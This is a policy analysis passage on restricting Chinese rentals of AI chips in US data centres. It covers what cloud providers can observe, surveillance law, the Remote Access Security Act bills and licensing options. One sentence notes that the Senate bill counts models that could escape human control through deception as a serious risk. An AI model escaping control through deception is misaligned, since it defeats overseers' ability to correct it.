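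Washington needs the help of governments such as Malaysia's, because American agents cannot inspect a data centre in Johor without it. A ban on rentals inside the United States would require nothing from those governments. It might also make the November rule easier to defend. Washington now restricts Chinese customers in Malaysia but lets American data centres serve them, so Malaysia can reasonably complain that the rule favours American business.

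### Would a ban at home provoke as much?

A ban limited to US-located data centres would probably provoke less anger than the November rule. The complaints about long-arm jurisdiction and trade with other countries' companies would not apply. Every government regulates business on its own soil, and China lets foreign cloud companies operate there only through Chinese partners. The ban would also end far fewer rentals. Extending it to American providers' overseas sites would remove much of the diplomatic advantage.

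But Beijing has retaliated against domestic American measures before. In August 2026, it responded to restrictions that the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, had placed on Chinese companies. It tightened export controls on drones and their key components, opened a security review of imported printers and copiers, and put six American entities on its countermeasure list. The commerce ministry called these measures "overall restrained" and threatened more if the restrictions continued, according to China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026). Beijing has so far done less in response to the November rule, which deprived Chinese AI developers of much more computing power.

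A response on the scale of August's therefore seems more likely than another general restriction on rare earths. The risk of a general restriction would be greater if Chinese companies had moved to American data centres in large numbers, because the ban would then cut off their last big legal source of Blackwell chips. It would also be greater in early January, when Beijing has to decide whether to renew its mineral waivers and could punish Washington by letting them lapse.

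## What does the US learn from Chinese use of American clouds?

The United States could learn a lot from Chinese companies that rent American machines, but there is little public evidence that it does. If it banned rentals in US data centres, it would lose the chance to observe only about 5% of China's computing power, and ByteDance uses most of that 5%. Providers say they don't watch what customers run, and the law discourages them from telling the government what they notice. The surveillance power best suited to collecting this information lapsed in June 2026. A reporting requirement would probably give the government more information than open access does now.

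US agencies might be able to learn through the cloud how advanced Chinese AI developers are, which Tan presents as an argument against a ban. Tan does not claim that agencies do learn this, and calls the value of such intelligence an open question. Its value depends first on what a cloud provider can observe.

### What a provider can see

A cloud company collects much of the relevant information just to run its business. Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues made this point in *Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper that proposed using providers as intermediaries in AI regulation. They argued that a provider can work out how much computing power a job used, and whether it was, for example, large-scale training or inference, without reading the customer's code or data.

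Take a Chinese company that rents 10,000 B200s in Virginia for 60 days. The provider knows who signed the contract, who pays the bills and where the engineers appear to log in from, though a reseller or a virtual private network can disguise the real user. It also knows how many chips the customer has and for how long. A B200 can perform about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 60 days is about 5.2 million seconds:

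10,000 × 2,250 × 10¹² × 5.2 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

That figure is a maximum, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of it, or 4.7 × 10²⁵ operations. Both figures would double if the customer trained with 8-bit numbers. The provider can therefore estimate the largest model the customer could have trained, but it can't tell whether the customer trained one model, a hundred small ones or none.

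Network and power patterns help a cloud provider tell what type of AI job a customer is running. In a large training run, all the chips work on the same step, exchange results and start the next step together. The servers send enormous amounts of data to each other but little to or from the outside world, and the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls in rhythm. When a cluster serves a chatbot, requests arrive from outside all day, and the load follows users' waking hours. In 2022, Tang and colleagues released usage logs from an MIT supercomputer so that others could develop software to recognise types of AI job from such records. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because it mixes training with inference. A customer could also run dummy jobs to mislead the provider, but that would waste expensive chips.

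Storage traffic gives a clue to the model's size. In a common training set-up, a checkpoint takes up about 14 bytes per parameter, because it holds the training algorithm's running averages as well as the weights. If the cluster writes a 14-terabyte file every few hours, the model probably has about a trillion parameters. The provider could then try to estimate how much text the customer trained it on. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token:

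4.7 × 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 8 trillion tokens

But many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If this one used 50 billion of its trillion, the same computing power would be enough to train it on nearly 160 trillion tokens. The provider can't tell from outside which estimate is closer, or whether the model is any good.

For the US to learn how a Chinese cloud customer built its model and what the model can do, someone has to inspect the customer's work. The code would reveal the model's design and the developer's methods. The training data might include answers copied from an American model, which would be evidence of distillation. Testers could use the weights to measure the model's hacking ability before its release.

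| What the provider examines | What it reveals about a training run | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Contract, payments and logins | Who is renting, if the customer is honest | The real user behind a reseller |
| Chip-hours and cluster size | The most computing power the run could have used | Whether the chips trained anything |
| Network, storage and power patterns | Probable type of job, rough model size, start and finish | Data, methods and quality |
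| Code, data and weights | Nearly everything about the model | What the customer later does with it |

How much a cloud provider can see also depends on the service. On a managed platform, the provider's own software schedules the jobs, so it records their settings and errors. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer may control the whole server, leaving the provider with little more than data from its network switches and power meters. If a Chinese company runs its own data centre in the United States, there may be no independent provider to observe its use of the chips.

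### What encryption hides

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and on the network, but a chip has to decrypt the data to use them. A provider that controls the machine could then copy the decrypted data from memory.

Confidential computing is meant to stop cloud providers from reading what their customers run. The hardware isolates a running job even from the provider's administrators, and Nvidia has built the feature into its data centre chips since the H100. Before uploading anything sensitive, the customer checks an attestation, a signed report from the hardware that confirms which software is running. If the system works as designed, the provider can't read the code, data or weights even under a court order. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) describes the same limit for encrypted messages, where a provider can't hand over content it can't decrypt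 but still has account details and connection records.

A Chinese developer that used confidential computing would therefore hide what is in the last row of the table, but not its chip-hours or electricity use. Attestation could even help the government, because a customer could use it to prove that it was running a recommender system without disclosing the system. This would require the customer to cooperate and officials to trust the attested software.

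### How the government could get the data

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) has been the most powerful legal route. Each year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence certified how intelligence agencies would choose their targets, and a special court reviewed the procedures. The government could then direct American providers to hand over the communications of foreigners outside the United States without a separate court order for each one. Mondaq's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* explains that providers had to comply. The agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025, but the public does not know whether any of them worked for Chinese AI developers. In 2024, Congress extended the duty to assist to what Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme, called in testimony "a dizzying range" of companies.

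Tan wrote in May 2026, before Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders remain valid until they expire and that, according to lawmakers, the court approved the latest ones in March for one year. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026) reports that some members of Congress wanted to use the annual defence bill to restore the power. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the bill's negotiated text on 8 December.

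Unless Congress renews Section 702, the agencies will generally need a court order for each target once the existing orders expire. They will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. A Chinese army laboratory would easily meet that test. ByteDance is a private company, so the government would need evidence that Beijing controlled it or that the employees in question worked for the state. The attorney general can authorise some surveillance without a court, but not of a commercial data centre in Virginia, because this power covers only channels that foreign powers alone use and property that they openly and exclusively control.

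Section 702 of FISA bars intelligence agencies from targeting US persons, which include most companies incorporated in the United States. The agencies could target an engineer in Beijing who logs in to the rented servers, but not the American subsidiary that signed the contract.

Investigators can also use a subpoena to get a customer's name, address, payment details and login times. They need a court order for more detailed records and usually a warrant, based on probable cause of a crime, for content. BIS can issue subpoenas to enforce export controls, but an ordinary rental in Virginia is legal, so there is no violation to investigate. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers served with such orders to produce data they control abroad, so investigators can demand data from Oracle's machines in Johor. A purely Malaysian operator is much harder to compel. US investigators are therefore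 better off if Chinese companies that rent overseas use an American provider.

BIS could also require reports as a condition of a licence, but remote access to chips in the United States requires no licence. When Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced the Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act, McCormick said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" for such access, according to MyChesCo's *Senators Target Cloud Loophole as AI and Chip Security Risks Mount*. The November 2026 rule has since made it possible for BIS to attach reporting conditions to licences overseas.

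### What keeps providers from reporting

A provider that notices suspicious activity can't simply report it to the Commerce Department. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids companies that offer computing to the public from voluntarily giving the government customers' content or records. Exceptions include cases where the customer consents or someone's life is in danger. Customers can sue over improper disclosures, as the Congressional Research Service notes, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2011 that the law also protects foreigners. The House committee on China refers to "extraordinary legal risks" in *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026).

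The law doesn't fully explain why cloud providers disclose so little. Its ban on sharing records, as opposed to content, covers only disclosures to government bodies, and the share of a company's chips that serves Chinese customers would probably not identify any one customer. The four big American cloud companies probably had commercial reasons for refusing to give ChinaTalk that figure, since customers value privacy and no provider would want the bad publicity.

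In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar proposed the *Cloud Security Act* (2026), which would add exceptions to the disclosure ban. Providers could then voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries, according to Gottheimer's press release, *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026). The House referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee on 30 June.

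Moolenaar said the bill would "require" cloud companies to verify their users' identities, but Gottheimer's office describes only voluntary reports. The identity checks come from an earlier Gottheimer draft, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026). Under that draft, providers would have had to tell the intelligence agencies when a customer was associated with a "specified foreign entity", a term from tax law that covers Chinese companies. The Commerce Department would also have told Congress every year how customers used infrastructure as a service and what percentage of them were such entities. That percentage would have been of limited use because it counted customers rather than chips, so ByteDance, with perhaps 60,000 Blackwells, would have counted the same as a start-up renting a single server.

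The Cloud Security Act would help if, for example, a support engineer repairing a fault noticed files from a Chinese missile institute. It would do little in the more common case, where nobody looks at the customer's files. A provider would also have to choose to report a paying customer, possibly one of its largest. Since US law allows most Chinese rentals, it may be hard to say what counts as misuse, apart from the weapons and military-intelligence work that providers are already barred from knowingly supporting.

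### Is anyone looking?

Cloud companies generally say that they do not monitor customers' workloads, partly to protect privacy. The government's public behaviour suggests that it also knew little about Chinese use of American clouds. BIS did not begin mapping Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips until August 2026, and then only for chips outside the US. It may have had little reason to measure a market that it doubted it could regulate. Stanciuc reported at the time that the Commerce Department had shelved its own draft rules, and that it was unclear whether BIS could police cloud deals at all.

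Outside analysts can't supply the missing information. Even in the best estimate of ByteDance's American rentals, the high end is 20 times the low end. A few cloud companies could probably answer the question quickly from their billing records.

None of this reveals much about the intelligence agencies. The National Security Agency would not announce that it was reading ByteDance's files, and it might not tell BIS either. Michael Kratsios's claim that Moonshot had "likely" trained its models in Thailand sounds like a guess, but an official with secret evidence might use the same word to protect the source. The agencies could therefore be collecting valuable intelligence in secret. But the public record suggests that the officials who write the chip rules were not getting a regular count of Chinese rentals, the most basic information that access to American clouds could provide.

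### Would Chinese companies run revealing work there?

If Chinese companies avoid American data centres because they fear surveillance, as Tan suspects, the agencies lose the chance to monitor the customers that interest them most. But Tan cites no evidence for this motive, and Rogelberg's article only repeats Tan's explanation. The companies could also be staying away for other reasons, such as the risk that Congress might outlaw the rentals.

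ByteDance's large American rentals show that fear of surveillance does not deter every Chinese company. But a company can divide its work. ByteDance might process TikTok videos in Virginia and develop its next language model in Johor, and US agencies would then see mostly what it did not mind showing them. The chips that Moonshot reportedly used or sought were all outside the United States. A developer with military ties would have even more reason to avoid American machines.

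A ban would not blind the agencies, because they have other ways to follow Chinese AI. Many Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, which American testers can then examine. Access to the cloud would add most in the months before a release, and for models and methods that the developer keeps secret. Those months could matter if, for instance, a new model could find software flaws that American companies needed time to fix.

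If the November rule drives frontier training onto American clouds, US agencies could learn more from those clouds. A ban would then deprive the agencies of more information. It would also deny China more, because a training run worth watching usually produces a valuable model. Watching the run does not reduce the model's value to China unless the US government acts on what it learns, for example by cutting off the customer before the run finishes.

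### What reporting could add

Even the least intrusive records would be useful. If ByteDance's use jumped from 10,000 chips to 60,000, officials would have some warning of a large training run before the new model appeared. They could compare a developer's claims of low training costs with its chip-hours, and see whether the November rule was driving customers to Virginia. A ban would end these records for customers who obeyed it, and those who evaded it would appear under false names.

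This is a good argument for collecting the records, but a weaker one for the present policy, which leaves most of them with the providers.

| Policy for US data centres | What Washington would learn |
|---|---|
| Open access, as now | What agencies find through surveillance or individual investigations |
| Open access with the Cloud Security Act | The same, plus what providers choose to report |
| Licence or reporting duty | Identity, chip-hours and stated purpose of each large customer known to be Chinese |
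| Ban | Mainly what investigators discover about evasion |

If rentals required a licence, BIS could question customers before they used any chips. It could also require them to consent to disclosure, which would remove much of the providers' legal risk. Suppose a customer declares that it will run recommendations for an online shop, but its servers then work in lockstep for two months with almost no outside traffic. The provider would have grounds to ask why without having read any of the customer's code. Because lying to BIS in a licence application is an offence, the mismatch would also give investigators a reason to seek a subpoena or warrant, which they lack when the rental needs no licence.

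Open reporting would also have a commercial advantage over secret surveillance. Section 702 covers German and Japanese users of American clouds as much as Chinese ones, and news of spying gives all of them a reason to look for another provider. Requiring providers to report the chip-hours of large Chinese customers would worry other foreign customers less.

Some Chinese companies would leave American clouds rather than accept such reports, or would rent through a reseller that hid their names. But large overseas rentals now need a licence too, so a company that wants to avoid official attention is limited to small clusters, smuggled chips or whatever it can find in China.

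## How could a restriction be written and enforced?

BIS probably needs a new law before it can restrict rentals in US data centres. The Remote Access Security Act (RASA) would give it that authority but would not ban anything by itself. BIS would still have to write regulations defining which customers count as Chinese, which chips and uses are covered, and how large a rental can be before it needs a licence. Some plausible definitions would not cover even ByteDance, the largest known customer.

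### Why BIS probably needs a new law

BIS can control exports and certain kinds of support for weapons programmes and foreign military intelligence, but these powers do not cover renting out chips in Virginia to a company building a chatbot.

BIS could withdraw its advisory opinions, which only record how it reads the law, and declare that renting these chips to Chinese companies is an export. It might then have to defend that reading in court, even though the chips never leave the country. BIS could also revive the control on model weights, which do leave the country. But under that control, a Chinese company could still use American chips for experiments or to run a finished model whose weights it had uploaded itself.

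Senator Dave McCormick says BIS has no authority over such rentals. Others are more cautious. IAPS writes that export controls "do not clearly reach" rented computing power, and Tan writes that BIS has "limited tools" for US data centres.

The president might be able to act without Congress under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 law behind most US sanctions. It lets the president prohibit many dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. But when President Trump tried to use it against TikTok in 2020, federal judges blocked him, partly because the law exempts "informational materials" such as films and publications. ByteDance could argue that model weights are informational materials too.

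### RASA's two versions

The House first passed a *Remote Access Security Act* (2024) in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. On 12 January 2026, Representative Michael Lawler brought a new version to the floor under suspension of the rules, a procedure for widely supported bills that limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority (*Remote Access Security Act*, 2026, in the Congressional Record). The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22.

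The Senate has its own *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), which McCormick and another Republican, Tom Cotton, introduced with the Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons. It is much narrower than the House's *Remote Access Security Act*:

| | House version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access BIS could restrict | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
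| Items | Anything subject to US export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List |
| Services | Any network connection | Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) |
| Where the user is | Anywhere other than where the item is | Outside the United States, and not where the item is |
| What the Commerce Secretary must determine | Use of the item "could pose a serious risk" | Use of the item "has demonstrated a serious risk" |
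| Expiry | None | After 10 years |

US export jurisdiction extends to nearly every American product, including those that need no licence for most destinations. In principle, the House version would therefore let BIS regulate a Brazilian company's use of American accounting software. BIS would first have to find a serious risk, but the bill would set few other limits. Tan reports that industry groups and foreign governments are wary of such broad power.

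The Senate version has the opposite problem. The phrase "has demonstrated" suggests that BIS must have evidence of a risk before it acts, which could be too late if the customer has already downloaded a dangerous model. The bill's examples of such risks include surveillance that undermines human rights and the training of models that automatically find and exploit software flaws, make biological weapons easier to build, or escape human control through deception. A general-purpose chatbot might qualify if it were good enough at hacking, but otherwise it might not, even if it helped a Chinese developer catch up with American rivals.

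Both versions probably have a gap for Chinese companies' American subsidiaries. The Export Control Reform Act treats a company organised in the United States as a US person, so ByteDance's American subsidiary would not be a "foreign person" under the House version. The Senate version covers a subsidiary with a Chinese parent, but only when the user is outside the United States. Under either text, the subsidiary could have staff in California run a training job in Virginia and then send the weights to Beijing. BIS might argue that the parent was the real user, but Congress could remove the doubt by covering Chinese-owned subsidiaries wherever their staff are.

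The Senate version may also miss a Chinese company that builds its own data centre in Virginia, because the company is not clearly renting a cloud service. The House version covers any network connection, so it would not depend on whether the company is renting one.

Both versions cover foreign providers as well as US ones. BIS could restrict access to American chips in a foreign company's data centre, whether in Virginia or Malaysia, which would close the loophole left by a ban on US providers alone.

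### Where the bill stands

The Senate version was still awaiting a vote on 30 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The law firm gave it a "meaningful chance" of passing, either alone or as part of the annual defence bill. RASA has not become law since, and if it is not enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

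In its *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Senate leaders to prioritise the bill, and FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorsed the House and Senate versions. But according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), Senate leaders planned in the summer to add three other chip bills to the defence bill: the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. These concern chip sales, smuggling and chipmaking equipment, as Rocco explains in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, and none of them controls rentals.

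Even if RASA passes, providers could go on serving Chinese customers until BIS wrote regulations. Freshfields points out that BIS could regulate a wide range of items or only certain chips, customers and uses. BIS could also leave the power unused. The Senate version would require the Commerce Secretary to tell Congress how any planned regulation would affect American cloud companies, and to report within a year on how to speed up licensing and protect customers' privacy.

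### Managed platforms and AI models

The Senate version takes its definition of IaaS from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. That definition leaves out platform as a service (PaaS), in which the provider controls the operating system.

The distinction between IaaS and PaaS has little to do with national security. If BIS restricted only IaaS, a provider could install the operating system and training tools itself and rent the same chips to the same Chinese customer as a managed platform. IAPS recommends adding PaaS to the bill, including any managed service that lets a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model. Congress might need to define "operate" more narrowly, because someone who sends questions to a model through a programming interface could arguably be operating it.

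Someone who uses an American chatbot arguably has remote access to the model as well as the chips. If RASA covered software as a service, such as chatbots, as IAPS thinks the House version does, BIS would have clear authority to decide which foreigners may use American AI models.

The government has already tried something similar without that authority. In 2026 the Commerce Secretary sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export or transfer two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere. According to IAPS, the letter relied on the controls for military intelligence and referred to sending or taking a model out of the United States. It was unclear whether this covered answering a foreigner's questions over the internet, but Anthropic cut off access to the models anyway. IAPS sees this as a reason for Congress to consider including SaaS and to define exactly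 what BIS may control, so that officials rely less on poorly suited laws.

A restriction on renting chips can work without covering software as a service (SaaS), because a chatbot's users cannot train their own models on the chips that run it. Covering SaaS would do more to limit distillation, but it would also affect a vast number of ordinary users. Congress could address distillation in a separate bill.

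### Who counts as Chinese?

The simplest test is the customer's location. A Chinese company could easily evade it by signing the contract through a subsidiary in Singapore. The test would also apply to the Shanghai branch of a German carmaker. The Senate version includes this test, although BIS could exempt customers like the carmaker by regulation.

A test based on where a company is incorporated would do worse. ByteDance and Alibaba are both incorporated in the Cayman Islands.

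The November 2026 rule depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in guidance of 31 May that the same test has applied to chip purchases since November 2023. Using it for domestic rentals too would let providers and chip sellers share their research on customers. But a start-up can escape both rules by moving its real headquarters to Singapore.

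Lawmakers could instead base the restriction on who owns a company's shares, as BIS did in its suspended affiliates rule. Since September 2025, Anthropic has similarly refused to serve customers that are more than half owned by companies headquartered in China.

An ownership test works badly on its own. ByteDance has said that international investors own about 60% of it, and Tencent's largest shareholder is a Dutch company. A rule based only on Chinese ownership could therefore miss two of the largest Chinese customers. An ownership test is more useful as an addition to the headquarters test, because it could catch a joint venture in Singapore that a Chinese company half owns but does not formally control.

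No such test directly measures whether a customer would give its models to the Chinese state. A Singaporean company with no Chinese owners could sell its model to a Chinese military contractor. The existing ban on knowingly supporting military intelligence would apply to the company's cloud provider only in narrow circumstances.

### Which chips, how many and for what?

BIS could cover every chip under control number 3A090, as it does abroad, or only the chips it presumptively refuses to license for export to China, which are Blackwell chips and anything else above the limits in its January 2026 rule. The broader rule would oddly forbid ByteDance to rent an H200 in Virginia while BIS considers licences to ship H200s to ByteDance in China. But the narrower rule would let customers rent older chips in large numbers, and 100,000 H100s could still train a frontier model in about a month.

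The number of customers BIS would have to review depends on the threshold. If BIS copied the November rule's limit of 12 million TPP, renting more than about 333 B200s would require a licence. Tan suggests reviewing applications only for clusters big enough to train frontier models. That would spare many companies the paperwork, but it would also let customers run experiments and serve models on smaller clusters without review.

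A limit on chip-hours would track training compute more closely than a limit on TPP. A customer that rents 300 B200s for a year gets more total compute than one that rents 3,000 for a month, but only the larger cluster exceeds the November threshold. However, neither the provider nor BIS would know at the start of an open-ended contract whether the customer would reach the chip-hour limit.

Policymakers may also want to exempt ordinary commercial work, such as the video streaming, business storage and software services Tan mentions. The easiest way is to leave less powerful chips out of the rule, because a provider knows which chips it rents out without looking at the customer's work. An exemption for a particular use of powerful chips, such as the November rule's exemption for recommender systems, requires someone to find out what the customer is doing.

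### One customer under different rules

Take the Singapore subsidiary of a company in Hangzhou. The parent owns all of it, and it rents 1,000 H100s from an American provider in Virginia to train a language model:

1,000 × 15,832 ≈ 15.8 million TPP

The subsidiary would need a licence to buy even one of those chips, but it can rent all 1,000 today. With them, it could take about four months to repeat the training run that DeepSeek reported for V3. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take eight years.

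| Rule for US data centres | Does it restrict the rental? | An easy way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Current law | No | None needed |
| Licence for customers located in China | No | None needed |
| Licence if the ultimate parent is in China | Yes | Hide the parent |
| The same, but only above 12 million TPP | Yes | Rent 750 chips, or split the order |
| The same, but only for Blackwell-class chips | No | None needed |
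| The same, but only for frontier-scale clusters | No | None needed |
| Licence under the Senate's RASA, if BIS used its full scope | Yes | Use a managed platform |
| Identity checks and reports | No, but the provider must report the parent | Hide the parent |

If the same chips were in Malaysia, the operator would already need a licence under the November rule.

A headquarters test has to include the ultimate parent, or it would miss customers like the subsidiary. A high threshold would still let this customer through. Its rental alone would do little for China's frontier training, but a hundred similar rentals would add up to 100,000 H100s, enough to serve many users or run many experiments.

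### The 2024 proposal to check customers' identities

The US government began trying to make cloud providers identify their customers before it restricted exports of AI chips. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at foreign hackers who rented American servers and disappeared before investigators could trace them. The order required the Commerce Department to make cloud infrastructure (IaaS) providers verify the identity of foreign customers. It also allowed the department to prohibit or limit accounts for foreigners or countries that it linked to malicious cyber activity.

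President Biden added AI to the plan in October 2023. His executive order told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could be used for cyberattacks.

The Commerce Department published its proposed rule on 29 January 2024. Providers would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, and to identify the people who owned at least a quarter of the customer or otherwise controlled it. They would also have had to make their foreign resellers run similar checks. The rule would have covered customers from every foreign country and accounts of any size.

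That breadth suited a rule against hackers, who may need only one server, but was a poor fit for chip controls. Providers would have had to check a Canadian hobbyist, although the government's concern about AI training involves a few customers with thousands of chips. Identifying a customer's individual owners also would not necessarily have shown where the customer's ultimate parent was headquartered.

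The department never finalized the rule. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's order, including its instruction to collect reports on AI training. He did not revoke his own 2021 order, so a later administration could still use it to require identity checks without waiting for RASA.

A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires Chinese buyers importing H200s to use "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. A provider in the US that rents out more powerful chips has no equivalent duty.

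### Five options compared

The government could leave US data centres open to Chinese customers, require identity checks and reports, require licences for large rentals, or ban rentals to Chinese customers altogether. It could also steer Chinese customers to approved US providers by refusing licences for rentals abroad and supervising rentals in the United States.

| Option | Threat reduced | Business lost | Information gained |
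|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | None | None | Whatever agencies collect for themselves |
| KYC and reporting | Little directly | Customers that refuse to be identified | Who rents, how many chips and for how long |
| Licences above a threshold | From little to nearly as much as a ban, depending on what BIS approves | Some of what a ban would cost | The same, plus the customer's stated purpose |
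| Full ban | About 5% of China's computing power now; more if overseas customers would have moved to the US | About $1.6 billion a year at first, much of it recoverable | Mainly evidence of evasion |
| Channelling to US providers | Less than closing every route | None; US providers would gain customers | The most, if providers must report |

Jensen Huang supports letting Chinese companies rent the chips in American data centres, and Tan notes that this may preserve intelligence, market share and leverage. Lawler calls cloud rentals the "weakest link" in US export controls. The case for leaving American data centres open has weakened since the November rule restricted the alternatives.

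**KYC and reporting** appeals to people who want better information before they restrict anything. Tan suggests starting with strict checks on companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, and auditing customers that use more than a certain amount of computing power. Representative Josh Gottheimer once drafted mandatory checks, but his later bill (described in *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act*, 2026) relies on voluntary reports. Providers can object to the cost and to collecting more personal data. Supporters of a ban have a more basic objection, that filing a report doesn't stop a Chinese company from training the same model.

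**Licensing** is already US policy for chips abroad, so extending it to chips in Virginia would treat the two locations alike. BIS could approve a recommender system, refuse a frontier training run and attach reporting conditions to anything in between. Critics on one side can object to delays and uncertainty for American companies, and those on the other to how much the decisions depend on individual officials. In the November rule, BIS promises case-by-case review, which gives a provider little idea of its chances. Congress could reduce this uncertainty by requiring BIS to presume denial for frontier training and to publish how many applications it approves.

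**A full ban** would be simpler. FDD Action's endorsement of RASA comes close to describing one, saying that foreign adversaries would no longer be able to access technology they cannot buy. But RASA only gives BIS the power to impose a ban. Opponents cite lost business, possible retaliation and the information the United States would lose. A ban would also apply equally to a shopping site's recommendations and a new frontier model unless BIS or Congress wrote exemptions, and each exemption would bring back some of the work of licensing.

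**Channelling** would suit American cloud companies best and give the government the greatest power to cut customers off later. But in Rhodium Group's scenarios, it leaves the United States with a smaller lead in computing power than strict enforcement would. Malaysia would object to losing customers to American data centres, and US officials would have to be willing to stop a training run before it finished.

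Licensing has an advantage over channelling and a ban because BIS can adjust it. If few Chinese customers apply, BIS loses little by reviewing them carefully. If demand for thousands of chips arrives from Malaysia, BIS can start refusing applications without another vote in Congress. But a president could loosen the policy just as quickly in exchange for a trade concession.

### What identity checks can verify

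A cloud provider can confirm that a corporate customer exists, who signed on its behalf, and which bank account pays. It can search corporate registers and ask the customer for a chart of its owners. It can also compare the customer's declared location with where its engineers appear to log in.

Shell companies and virtual private networks make it much harder to prove that a customer isn't acting for someone else. A customer can also pass its first check honestly and resell its capacity a month later. Checks therefore need to continue after sign-up, especially when a customer's use suddenly changes.

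Large rentals are easier to check than small ones. At the price Tencent agreed to pay in Japan, renting 1,000 B200s costs $80 million. Few providers would commit that much hardware to a two-month-old company with no known business, even if the law didn't require them to check. An investigation costing $100,000 would add about 0.1% to the price. By contrast, one eight-chip server at the equivalent hourly rate brings in less than $600 a day, and a full investigation of the customer would cost far more than the rental. A size threshold would limit full investigations to rentals large enough to cover their cost.

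A cloud provider cannot tell when a customer stays below the licence threshold by splitting its rentals among several providers. Only an agency that receives reports from all of them could add up the rentals. BIS could require providers to report any rental of at least a tenth of the threshold, or about 76 H100s, and require a licence only when a customer's total reaches the threshold. A customer could still use a different shell company for each provider, but it would have to maintain several false identities, and a mistake with one could expose the rest.

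### Who would pay, and can BIS cope?

Tan expects most of the work of vetting customers to fall on cloud providers, which would raise their costs and reduce their revenue. The largest American providers already have compliance departments. A newer company with a few data centres would find the burden heavier and might refuse customers with complicated ownership, including innocent companies from Singapore or Hong Kong.

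Fines would also be easier to enforce against providers, because BIS has little hope of collecting them from companies in China. Both versions of RASA would extend the export law's penalties to remote access, including civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction. At Tencent's price, ByteDance's estimated 60,000 Blackwells would cost $4.8 billion, so an American provider that rented them out illegally would risk a fine of up to $9.6 billion. The House version defines remote access to include "negligent" access, which would give providers a reason to investigate. It does not lower the standard of proof for criminal cases.

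BIS would still need people to read reports, judge applications and investigate evasion. According to Tan's summary of assessments by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, hardware export compliance alone already stretches BIS thin. The long delay in listing Megaspeed supports that finding.

GAO's finding is a stronger argument against new duties overseas than against licensing at home. In Malaysia, BIS has to deal with many operators, find out where their chips are and ask another government for help. In the United States, ByteDance accounts for most of the known rentals. Its estimated 60,000 Blackwells come to about 2.2 billion TPP, or 180 times the November threshold, so BIS could cover much of the market by reviewing one company's contracts. It could also subpoena the provider and inspect the building, all within the United States.

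BIS's workload would depend on how many other Chinese companies moved to American data centres and how closely it checked what licensed customers did. A team that reviewed a few large contracts each year could manage with modest resources. If BIS had to decide whether thousands of small computing jobs were for recommendation systems or language models, it would need many more engineers or would have to trust the providers.
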